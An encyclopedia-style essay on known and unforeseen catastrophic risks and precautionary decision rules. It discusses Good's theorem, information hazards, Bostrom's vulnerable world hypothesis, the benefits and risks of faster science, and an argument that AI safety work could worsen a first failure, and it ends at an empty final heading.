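# Known and unknown catastrophic risks, and how precaution should deal with them

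## What known risks, unforeseen risks and precaution are

Over the past century, scientists and philosophers have described many ways human civilisation could come to ruin, including nuclear war, a pandemic from an engineered germ, severe climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these ideas are recent. Existential risks are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if the scientific establishment of 1930 had been asked to list the existential risks of the coming century, it would have missed most of those in his book.

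Ord gives his reasons in a footnote, quoted in the online essay *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, and biologists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s. The computer did not exist in 1930, and scientists did not seriously discuss artificial intelligence until the 1950s. The idea that human activity might warm the planet dates from 1896 but began to win support only in the 1960s. The 1930 survey is imaginary, and Ord judges its list by present-day fears, some of which may prove mistaken. Even so, if the list would have been so short in 1930, it is hard to see why today's should be complete.

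A known risk is a possible catastrophe that somebody has described, whether or not anyone knows its probability. An unforeseen risk, or unknown unknown, is one that nobody has yet described. Precaution means acting to protect against a serious possible harm before anyone has proven it. This is difficult for known risks when the evidence is thin, and harder still for unforeseen ones. Scientists in 1930, for example, would have had to take precautions against dangers that nobody had yet described.

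### Catastrophe and existential risk

A catastrophe is an outcome so bad that many people think it should be treated differently from ordinary losses, but the line between the two is less clear. *Catastrophic Risk*, by the philosopher Stefánsson, begins with a train accident at Kaprun in Austria that killed 155 people. The regional governor called it a catastrophe. Few would use that word for the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010, so the number of deaths alone cannot determine what counts as a catastrophe.

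Stefánsson reviews several attempts to define catastrophe better. Martin Peterson proposes measuring how desirable a person or a society finds each outcome (its utility) and counting as catastrophic every outcome at or below some threshold. Whether road deaths are catastrophic then depends on whether one treats them as a single outcome, as one might if they all followed from a decision to raise the speed limit. Posner defines a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what went before. Keeney compares risks with the same expected number of deaths, and holds that the risk of more deaths at a lower probability is more catastrophic. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Keeney's definition works only with exact probabilities. As Stefánsson points out, we therefore cannot use it to judge whether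 artificial intelligence or geo-engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) poses a catastrophic risk, although people routinely call both catastrophic risks.

The most severe catastrophic risks are existential. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. The word "prematurely" matters because, as Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe. Her examples also include catastrophes short of extinction. Survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime might permanently take control of the whole world, or climate change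 might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

Bostrom borrows a comparison from Derek Parfit to explain why some philosophers set this class apart. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everybody. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because civilisation might otherwise continue for a very long time. Greaves notes, however, that some theories of value do not imply that premature extinction would be enormously bad, or even bad at all. The class is also hard to apply in practice, because people living just after a global seizure of power could not be certain that it was permanent, or therefore that an existential catastrophe had taken place.

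### Grades of uncertainty

How we should respond to a catastrophic risk arguably depends on how much we know about its probability, and Stefánsson distinguishes four levels of such knowledge. At the highest level, people can estimate the probability numerically. For example, astronomers can calculate with good confidence the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth.

In the next grade, people can only compare how likely events are. Stefánsson's example is climate change, for which Wagner and Weitzman claim at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic social and economic consequences. This claim sets a lower limit on the probability without estimating it. It means that a climate catastrophe is at least as likely as drawing the single yellow ball from an urn that also holds nine red ones.

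Mere awareness is worse still. People know that a catastrophe is possible but can neither give its probability nor say whether it is more likely than other outcomes. Stefánsson puts the existential risk from artificial intelligence in this category. Experts often give a probability that AI will lead to human extinction, but he thinks they would readily admit they are guessing, and he doubts that it is prudent to base decisions on the exact figures.

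The most severe grade is unawareness. Nuclear weapons existed from 1945, but scientists did not think of nuclear winter, a collapse in temperatures caused by smoke from burning cities, until 1982 and 1983. In an interview quoted in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Ord says that people had talked since the early days about nuclear weapons ending the world, and he does not think they were misguided, even though they had not found the mechanism. People can therefore foresee a danger in general terms without foreseeing its exact form.

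Philosophers and economists use the terms deep uncertainty and radical uncertainty for situations where nobody can justify a single set of probabilities. The climate and AI examples both fit this definition. A known unknown is a question about an identified danger that people know they cannot yet answer, such as how likely AI is to cause extinction.

The grades have no sharp boundaries, because even a precise number comes from an analysis that may be wrong. Bostrom makes this point about very small probabilities. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a hidden flaw. If the disaster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance given that flaw, the possibility of the flaw contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. These numbers are invented, but whenever a calculated risk is tiny,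 most of the remaining danger may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

Unawareness can also be conscious, meaning that a person realises there may be relevant outcomes she has not thought of. Stefánsson holds that if she has no such suspicion, it makes no sense to ask how she should respond to the catastrophe she has missed, although one can ask whether it was reasonable of her to be so unaware. Conscious unawareness does raise a question of rational choice, and he finds no consensus on the answer.

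Awareness growth, the experience of coming to conceive of a possibility one had not considered, always takes people by surprise. Yet people apparently learn to recognise situations in which surprises are more likely. The central puzzle of Steele and Stefánsson's book *Beyond Uncertainty* is how both can be true. An engineer working with an entirely new material, for instance, has more reason to expect surprises than someone laying bricks.

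### Dangers already here and dangers still to come

Some unforeseen risks are already possible but have not been noticed. Others will become possible only with future technology. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* distinguishes the two because they call for different responses. If an unnoticed danger already exists, the risk of an imminent catastrophe is higher than people suppose, and thinking harder about possible sources of danger might uncover it. Thinking harder would probably do little to predict dangers that depend on future inventions, which affect the risk over the coming century more than over the coming year.

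Most of the risks that Ord's scientists would have missed in 1930 depended on future inventions, such as fission bombs and engineered viruses. Nuclear winter, between 1945 and the early 1980s, was a danger that already existed but had not been recognised. Climate change fits neither description well, since the hypothesis had been in print since 1896 but was not yet accepted in 1930. A list of dangers can therefore also leave out risks that have been proposed but not accepted.

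How many unforeseen risks remain depends partly on how finely one describes them. One comment on the essay suggests that headings such as pandemics or artificial intelligence are so broad that few dangers may fall outside them, though new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe could still come as a surprise. The essayist had tried to classify all the risks but gave up after about a dozen categories, one of which was extinction because people worldwide lost the motivation to reproduce. Adding categories at that level of detail was easy, but they did not explain where a danger would come from or how likely it was.

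### Expected utility and maximin

The standard rule for choosing under risk is to maximise expected utility. One takes each possible outcome of an option, multiplies its utility by its probability, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Here A is the option, o₁ to oₙ are its possible outcomes, u gives their utilities and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. Maximin is a more cautious rule that doesn't use probabilities: one chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a government must approve or reject a new technology that would bring a moderate benefit if safe.

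| Option | The technology would be safe (probability 0.99) | The technology would cause a catastrophe (probability 0.01) | Expected utility | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | −500 | 4.9 | −500 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that maximises expected utility approves the technology, but would reject it if the probability of catastrophe rose above about 2 per cent. A government that follows maximin rejects it, and would do so even if the probability fell to one in a billion.

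In intermediate cases, the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. If the range is, say, 1 to 3 per cent, the expected utility of approval runs from 4.9 down to −5.3. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule compares options by their lowest expected utility in the range, so a government following it would reject the technology. Stefánsson mentions this rule for cases in which people know limits on a probability but not its value, and plain maximin as one candidate for cases of mere awareness.

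Under expected utility theory, catastrophes are not a special case. Someone who follows it would accept a small enough probability of human extinction in exchange for a 0.1 per cent rise in world output. Many will find this unacceptable, but Stefánsson points out that people accept a slight risk of death when they cross the road to pick up a dropped ten-dollar bill. Maximin also has odd results. Bostrom argues that no action removes existential risk entirely, so the worst case is always extinction, and a follower of maximin would have to choose whatever is most enjoyable on the assumption that extinction is near. He rejects the implication that we "ought all to start partying" as implausible.

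Both rules also assume that the table has all its columns, but an unforeseen risk is a missing column. A consciously unaware government suspects that a column is missing, but has no utility, and often no probability, to enter in it.

### Precautionary principles

A precautionary principle is any rule that calls for or permits protective action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proven the harm. The philosopher Daniel Steel divides such principles into three parts, and people who believe in precaution can disagree about all three. Munthe (2020) adopts this scheme in *Precautionary Principle*. The harm condition sets how bad the possible outcome must be, the knowledge condition sets how much evidence there must be for it, and the recommended precaution may be anything from further research to a ban.

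The best-known wordings differ in this way. One is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments proclaimed at a conference in Rio de Janeiro that June. Its harm condition is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", and its knowledge condition is met if "full scientific certainty" is missing. The principle only bars states from citing that lack of certainty as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. States may still delay for other reasons, and they apply the approach only "according to their capabilities".

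In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a more demanding text at Wingspread, a conference centre in the United States. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which had convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The text covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment, even if the harm is neither serious nor irreversible. Its knowledge condition is close to Rio's, since it calls for action even if science has not fully established some links between cause and effect. But the response it calls for is much stronger: people should take precautionary measures, and whoever proposes the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. The text does not mention cost-effectiveness, although the participants did ask for all the alternatives to be examined,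 "including no action".

Rio comes close to what Munthe calls the weak idea of precaution, that it may be acceptable to act on weak evidence when much is at stake. Wingspread is nearer to the strong idea, that there is reason to prevent a potentially very harmful activity until somebody has shown that its risks are not too serious. The difference matters a good deal for unforeseen risks. Both texts refer to threats, so a danger that nobody has described would not trigger either one. But once a described threat triggers the Wingspread rule, the proponent has to show that the whole activity is harmless, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so without ruling out harms that no one has thought of.

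Precautions have downsides, which Munthe calls the price of precaution. These include the new risks that a protective measure creates. For example, a country may build nuclear reactors as a precaution against climate change or refuse them as a precaution against accidents. Munthe argues that a sound principle has to weigh this price against the moral price of taking no precaution. Some critics claim that strong precautionary principles forbid every available option, including precaution itself.

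### Two questions about learning of a danger

People now know of dangers that the scientists of 1930 would have missed. Whether this makes them safer depends on whether learning of a danger should raise their estimate of the total risk and whether it changes the risk itself, two questions that are easy to confuse. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. For someone who cannot tell, even an empty cave is unsafe in the sense that matters for a decision. If she finds fresh tracks at the entrance, she should think a lion more likely, but the tracks do not affect whether one is there. Her danger changes only if she acts differently because of them.

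Learning more about a risk can lower the estimate of it. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* quotes Ord's remark that asteroids might look like a very plausible cause of extinction until one reflects that humanity has lasted 2,000 centuries without such an impact. Newly described dangers have no comparable record, so they may look worse than older ones simply because people understand them less. The essay argues that this is unpersuasive as a general explanation, because earlier history so little resembles a world with modern technology and nuclear weapons.

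Knowledge of a risk changes the risk itself when people act on it. They may guard against the danger. Ord expects such efforts to grow, and gives this as his main reason for not rating unforeseen risks higher. People may also misuse what they learn. An information hazard is a danger that arises because true information spreads, as when a published account of a weapon helps somebody build one. An estimate of a risk can even move in the opposite direction from the risk itself. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for the Earth early enough for engineers to deflect it, everyone would have reason to think the world more dangerous than before, even though the discovery had made it safer.

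## Theory: does learning about catastrophes make people safer?

Decision theory implies fairly clearly that a person who learns something in private and at no cost should expect the knowledge to help her, or at worst to make no difference. But knowledge of catastrophic dangers is rarely private. Scientists publish it, and what readers do with it can make the world safer or more dangerous for everyone.

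### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered with a proof in a 1967 note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reconstructs the proof and finds similar arguments in earlier work by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

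Good considers a person who has several acts to choose from and a list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. She can choose now, or she can first make an observation that costs nothing. Write P(h, e) for the probability that hypothesis h is true and the observation gives result e, and u(a, h) for the utility of act a if h is true. The expected utilities of her two plans are:

Choose now: maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h)

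Observe first: Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h)

The lines differ only in where "max" appears. If she chooses now, she must pick one act for all possible results, whereas if she observes first, she can pick the best act for each result. She could still pick the same act every time, so observing first never has lower expected utility, and it has higher expected utility unless a single act is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare observing first to a government letting each state have the tax regime that suits it best. Total income cannot be lower than if the government imposed one regime on the whole country.

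Suppose a government must approve or reject a technology that is worth 10 if it is safe and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent. Approval has an expected utility of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2. Rejection is worth 0, so without a test the government rejects the technology. Suppose engineers can then run a free test that is always right. There is a 98 per cent chance that the test shows the technology is safe, in which case the government approves it and gains 10. Otherwise the government rejects it and loses nothing. Testing first therefore has an expected utility of 0.98 × 10 = 9.8.

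A less reliable test is worth less, but its value never falls below zero. If the test never raises a false alarm but misses one dangerous technology in ten, the government still approves after a pass, and testing is worth 9.8 − 2 = 7.8. If the test misses half the dangerous technologies, approval after a pass has an expected utility just below zero, so the government rejects the technology whatever the test shows, and the test is worth nothing.

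Information can make a decision-maker better off in expectation while also making a catastrophe more likely. With no test, the government rejects the technology and runs no risk of catastrophe. With the test that misses one danger in ten, it accepts a 0.2 per cent risk because the likely benefits are worth more. Good's theorem therefore does not show that learning about a danger makes the catastrophe less likely, even for a single rational decision-maker.

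The proof also assumes that the person revises her probabilities by the standard rule and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Her hypotheses must cover every possibility, so the theorem does not directly apply when she hears of a catastrophe that was not among them. She also needs exact probabilities, which most people thinking about catastrophic risks don't have. Ahmed and Salow note that Good later discussed a worry about people whose probabilities are imprecise, which he credited to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld.

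The observation must take no money or time and must not mean giving up other opportunities. Making it must also not affect any event on which the success of an act depends. This second condition can fail even when nobody else is involved. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel for its suspense. Looking up the villain before choosing would spoil the novel, so she may reasonably prefer to choose without knowing.

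### When other people learn too

In the example of the tested technology, rejection is worth 0 only if nobody else causes the catastrophe. Suppose the engineers publish their test and its result, and there is a probability q that somebody uses the information to cause the catastrophe. The expected loss from publication is 1,000q, which equals the 9.8 gained from testing when q is 0.98 per cent. If q is any higher, the government would have done better not to test.

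How easily q reaches 1 per cent depends on what the publication reveals. If the method of testing teaches people how to cause a comparable catastrophe, the danger exists whatever the result. But if only a bad result would help an attacker, the danger arises in 2 per cent of cases, and somebody would have to exploit a bad result 49 per cent of the time to cancel the gain.

Good's theorem fails here because learning has affected an event on which the government's success depends. Once the information is public, rejecting the technology no longer guarantees that there will be no catastrophe. Another way to describe the problem is as a hidden cost of learning. What Wheeler calls Bayesian lore holds that free information can never hurt, and that all supposed exceptions involve such a cost. On this view the theorem is still true, but it does not apply to the published test, which was never free.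 Under both descriptions, somebody has to estimate q.

The danger from the published test is an information hazard, and Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several forms. Detailed data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. So can a bare idea, such as the thought that nuclear fission might make a bomb, even without instructions. Drawing attention to public information can also be hazardous, because an attacker may not have known which of many published facts mattered. This is a problem for anyone who compiles lists of possible catastrophes, since warning about the most serious dangers also directs attackers to them.

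Running the test and keeping the result secret would preserve the full gain of 9.8, but the secrecy may not last. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, found it hard to see how anyone could contain the results of open biotechnology research, however dangerous they were. Researchers had recently published their accidental creation of a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that attempts to keep a field of science secret succeed for perhaps five years.

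### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extends the worry from a single discovery to all future technology. He pictures possible inventions as balls in an urn. White balls greatly improve human welfare, and black balls by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. An easy way to make nuclear explosions would be one example of a black ball.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means, roughly, that the world cannot reliably stop individuals from doing great harm or make all states cooperate. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

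In the simplest version of the model, each draw is independent of the others. If every ball has a probability p of being black, the probability of drawing at least one black ball in n draws is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 0.1 per cent, this would be about 10 per cent after 100 draws and 63 per cent after 1,000. It approaches certainty as the draws continue, however small p is. Bostrom therefore sees a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance.

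*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written for a contest in criticism of effective altruism, objects that inventions are not independent draws, because some protect against others. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment would make an engineered virus less dangerous, and if people invented them first, the virus might never have been a black ball. Bostrom accepts that a later invention may remove a vulnerability that an earlier one created. The essay concludes that people should draw more balls, and draw them faster. For example, if an urn holds one black ball and one antidote, drawing a single ball gives an even chance of disaster, but drawing both together is safe.

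Drawing several balls at once may not help much in a larger urn. Suppose there are 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one at a time, the antidote has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in time. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that it arrives before the black ball or together with it is still only about 55 per cent. Drawing faster can help more when people can survive for a while after a dangerous invention, because it brings the antidote sooner. But this works only if slow research is delaying the defence, and faster science will not do much to speed up treaty negotiations.

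The essay also assumes that every dangerous invention has an antidote and that a civilisation with all possible technologies would be safe. Bostrom had already given reasons to doubt that defences will keep up. The altered mousepox virus, for example, killed half of the vaccinated mice too. He also thought it considerably easier to build a destructive self-replicating microscopic robot than an effective defence against one.

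Knowledge of dangers matters in the urn model if people can tell something about a ball's colour before they draw it. Bostrom suggests they sometimes can, and advises against work on biological weapons and on laser isotope separation, a cheaper way to enrich uranium. The essay replies that the distant effects of research are very hard to foresee, so a regulator may block antidotes along with the dangers. A ban on laser enrichment would also mostly restrict firms that want it for nuclear power, and would do less to stop North Korea or Iran. These are good reasons to keep restrictions narrow, but they are weaker where the danger is obvious and few people could do the work.

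### Is faster science worth the risk?

The urn model does not show whether the benefits of the white balls outweigh the harm from the black ones. Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tries to calculate this for one danger, that small groups or individuals will engineer deadly viruses. He assumes that science will at some point make this much easier, and calls the period that follows the "time of perils". His model compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause makes people slightly poorer and less healthy in the long run but delays the time of perils by a year.

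He introduces the model with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. From then on everybody has an extra probability d of dying each year. An additional year of science brings one additional year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild will never live, so the expected cost is 2dU, where U is the utility of one lifetime. The benefits of science take so long to arrive that only the grandchild enjoys them. Her lifetime utility rises by a proportion x because she has a higher income and by a proportion y because she lives longer. Science is worth having if:

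2dU < (x + y)U, or d < (x + y)/2

Clancy estimates x at 0.125 per cent and y at 0.261 per cent, which puts the break-even value of d at about 0.2 per cent a year.

Clancy's full model also assumes that technical progress raises incomes by 1 per cent a year, and that a one-year pause in science would eventually cut this to 0.75 per cent for one year. He credits science with about 56 per cent of gains in life expectancy. In the model, the benefits take 74 years to reach the average person in the world, whereas an engineered virus could spread in weeks or months. The model also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps through advanced AI, that past trends no longer hold, so benefits in the distant future count for less.

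Clancy bases his estimates of the danger on forecasts from a tournament on existential risk, which he converts into yearly risks. The forecasts came from two groups, superforecasters (generalists with a good record on short-term questions) and biosecurity experts. The table gives results from the version of his model with more realistic assumptions about health. The return on science is how much more good a dollar does when spent on science than it does for someone who earns $50,000 a year.

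| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on a dollar of science, leaving out extinction | 68 times | 48 times |
| Extra yearly risk of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better | about 19,000 years of present world welfare | about 95 years of present world welfare |

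If extinction is left out, science is clearly worth having under both sets of forecasts. The return would be 69 without any time of perils, and would fall to zero only if the extra risk of death reached about 0.13 per cent a year, more than three times the experts' figure.

Extinction changes the result because it would also destroy whatever value the long-run future holds. On the superforecasters' figures, a year of science produces benefits worth about 0.03 years, or 11 days, of the present welfare of everyone alive, but adds one chance in 625,000 of extinction. It is therefore a bad bet if the future is worth more than about 0.03 × 625,000 years of present welfare (the 19,000 in the table). The experts put the chance at one in 4,375, which implies a threshold of 95 years, and many people would say the future is worth more than that. So the answer depends largely on a 143-fold disagreement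 about an event that has never happened, and only 14 biosecurity experts contributed to the higher estimate.

Clancy gives two reasons why a pause might achieve nothing or even do harm. Scientists may already have made the discoveries a bioterrorist needs, in which case stopping now would not delay the danger. Faster science might also shorten the time of perils by producing defences sooner. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has similarly argued that economic growth may get a society through a dangerous period more quickly, because richer societies spend more on safety.

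Clancy thinks there is about a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are right. If the experts are right instead, he sees an even chance that it is too late for a pause to help. If it is not too late, he sees an even chance that faster science would reduce the risk. This leaves about a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He recommends promoting science and reducing its dangers as separate goals.

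Clancy acknowledges that the 6 per cent could still dominate the decision if the losses were large enough, but he does not do the calculation, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. As a rough calculation, 6 per cent of the experts' risk is about one chance in 70,000, so a pause would be better if the future were worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present welfare. Including the cases in which faster science lowers the risk would raise that threshold. Even so, people who expect humanity to flourish for many thousands of years could accept all of his probabilities and still prefer the pause.

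### Could safety work make an AI failure worse?

People who learn of a danger often try to make the dangerous activity safer. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that doing this with AI may increase the harm. They compare AI development to a climb by someone who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. It would be wrong to give it to her, because it would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

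Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people do safety work than if they do not.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we should not do it.

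It follows that people should not do safety work on AI. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They do not object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not allow the instruments to become more dangerous later.

Optimists reject the first premise, because they think safety work might prevent a failure altogether. How effective it must be depends on how quickly the possible damage grows. Suppose that without safety work an early failure is certain and does 1 unit of harm, and that with safety work any failure would come later and do 10 units. Safety work is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the later failure to below 10 per cent. If the later failure would do 1,000 units, the chance must be below 0.1 per cent.

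Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so fast, because every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect control needs great precision, which destruction does not. Even if AI also helped with defence, a brief period in which the danger outpaced the defences could be disastrous. These reasons for concern are plausible, but they don't prove that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their replies may rest on empirical assumptions that need investigation.

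Another response, which challenges the second premise, is to limit the damage when a failure comes, as a net would under the climber. They answer that such measures face the same obstacles, cannot undo deaths, and may delay the failure until AI is more powerful. But they accept that some measures could both prevent failures and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climb safer and give the climber something to grab if she slipped, and they concede that climbing with handles could be a good idea.

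The argument also covers only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack will be the much bigger one on the town. We should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues give this example themselves, and reply that later AI disasters are not certain in the way these attacks are, and that losing the village might lead the town to improve its defences.

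This reply fits poorly with another part of their paper. Some critics hope that people would learn from a serious AI failure, and Cappelen and colleagues answer that human institutions may be too slow to apply the lessons. But if people learn little from failures, an early one only adds victims and protects nobody later. If people learn quickly, there is more reason to accept an early failure, but also more reason to think that safety work can succeed.

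Someone sure that the climber would fall would try to get her down as well as withhold the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. The argument is most convincing against safety work that mainly helps people build more powerful systems. They suggest, for instance, that AI will attract more funding if it seems safe, which could make a disaster happen sooner.

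### When a warning changes the risk

Whether a public warning makes people safer depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose there is an even chance that another country would build the technology in the example without testing it. This creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, half of the original 2 per cent. Publishing the test result removes that danger if the country would heed it, which roughly offsets a 1 per cent chance of misuse. If the country would ignore the result, publication only adds the chance of misuse.

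Publication is therefore most likely to protect people when it reaches those who would otherwise cause a catastrophe by accident, or those who can build a defence in time. It is most likely to endanger people when attackers learn something new from it and defenders either already know it or cannot respond quickly enough.

Some evidence suggests that scientists respond to new dangers. Clancy reports that funding for the American government's institute for infectious diseases rose sharply after the AIDS epidemic began, and again in the 2000s in anticipation of bioterrorism. About 5 per cent of academic papers published after May 2020 concerned covid-19. But AIDS and covid-19 had already killed many people before most of this work began. Bostrom argues that people cannot deal with existential risks by responding afterwards, because nobody would be in a position to learn from the mistake. Only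 the response to bioterrorism, which anticipated the danger, resembles what an existential risk would require.

A warning can also have no effect because nobody acts on it. In Good's theorem, information has no value to a person if it would not change her choice. A whole society can also fail to act on a warning that everyone believes, if nobody has enough reason to act alone. Bostrom points out that reducing existential risk benefits the whole world, so each country or company may leave it to others. He also notes that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

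## Precautionary principles as rules of choice

For many of the dangers people have described, nobody can give a reliable probability, so a government that hears a credible warning cannot work out which policy has the highest expected utility. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several precautionary rules for this situation. These rules mostly exclude the same options, but differ on what to choose instead and how much to give up for safety.

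Suppose a government can approve a new technology, reject it, or allow a trial in sealed facilities. The trial would bring some of the benefits, and any accident would stay inside the facilities. Nobody knows how likely the technology is to be dangerous.

| Option | The technology is safe | The technology is dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Run a trial | 6 | −5 | −5 |
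| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Maximin with conditions

Under maximin the government rejects the technology, because doing so rules out any outcome worse than 0. Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with one worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the person choosing is 99 per cent sure that the second would bring 15.

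The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule. In 2006, drawing on criteria from John Rawls, he argued that maximin is reasonable if four conditions hold:

1. The decision-makers cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or their knowledge is extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
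4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner thinks buying insurance meets these conditions. He thinks the dispute over climate policy is also about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable, and not about the rule itself.

If the government could only approve or reject, and cared little about a gain of 10, Gardiner's rule would require it to reject. When a trial is also an option, maximin rules it out too, but the trial's worst outcome, −5, is hardly unacceptable, so the third condition fails. Read literally, the rule then selects no option. A sensible reading would use it to exclude approval and let the government choose between the trial and rejection on ordinary grounds.

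The second condition is the most contentious, because people who badly need a technology may care a great deal about its benefits. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon appeals to justice. She compares a society that wastes money on needless climate precautions with one that takes none and suffers a runaway release of methane. She argues that if justice requires us to make the worst-off people, including those not yet born, as well off as possible, we should accept the risk of waste. She notes that this depends on a particular view of justice, and argues separately that we should not impose conditions on later generations that we could not accept ourselves.

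Minimax regret is another cautious rule, but it gives more weight to lost benefits. An option's regret in a given situation is how far it falls short of the best option in that situation, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the table, the largest possible regret is 1,000 for approval, 10 for rejection and 5 for the trial, so the government runs the trial.

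Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, gives an example in which maximin and minimax regret conflict. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, fail or prove unnecessary. He values the harm to animals that drink the treated water at −5 and the death of the lake at −12. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment, if the treatment fails, and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. But the greatest possible regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson sides with maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke, who defend minimax regret, think a precautionary rule should count the benefits people give up.

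### Rules for catastrophic harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, best known as a critic of precaution, objects to a very demanding principle that requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment. He proposes a narrower principle that covers only catastrophic harm. With that restriction, approval is the only option in the table that calls for special measures, but the government cannot determine from the restriction alone whether a trial is enough.

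Hartzell-Nichols's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is more detailed. Its eight conditions specify what counts as a catastrophe, what evidence is required, and what makes a precaution appropriate. Under a separate procedure, officials then list every available precaution, assess how well each would work, and decide who is responsible for carrying it out.

Daniel Steel's method for constructing precautionary rules starts from the principle that uncertainty must not be a reason for failing to act against a serious threat. The government sets a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the harm. It then adopts the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent rule, meaning one that does not recommend against its own precaution. Finally, it takes the cheapest precaution the rule allows, a requirement Steel calls efficiency. He defines proportionality as consistency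 and efficiency together.

If the target is to avoid any outcome below −100, both the trial and rejection meet it. If the two are then compared by the most that each might turn out to have given up, the trial does better, with 5 against 10 for rejection, so Steel's recipe selects the trial. With a stricter target of no harm at all, it would select rejection. The recipe does not settle which target to adopt.

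### Repeated exposure to ruin

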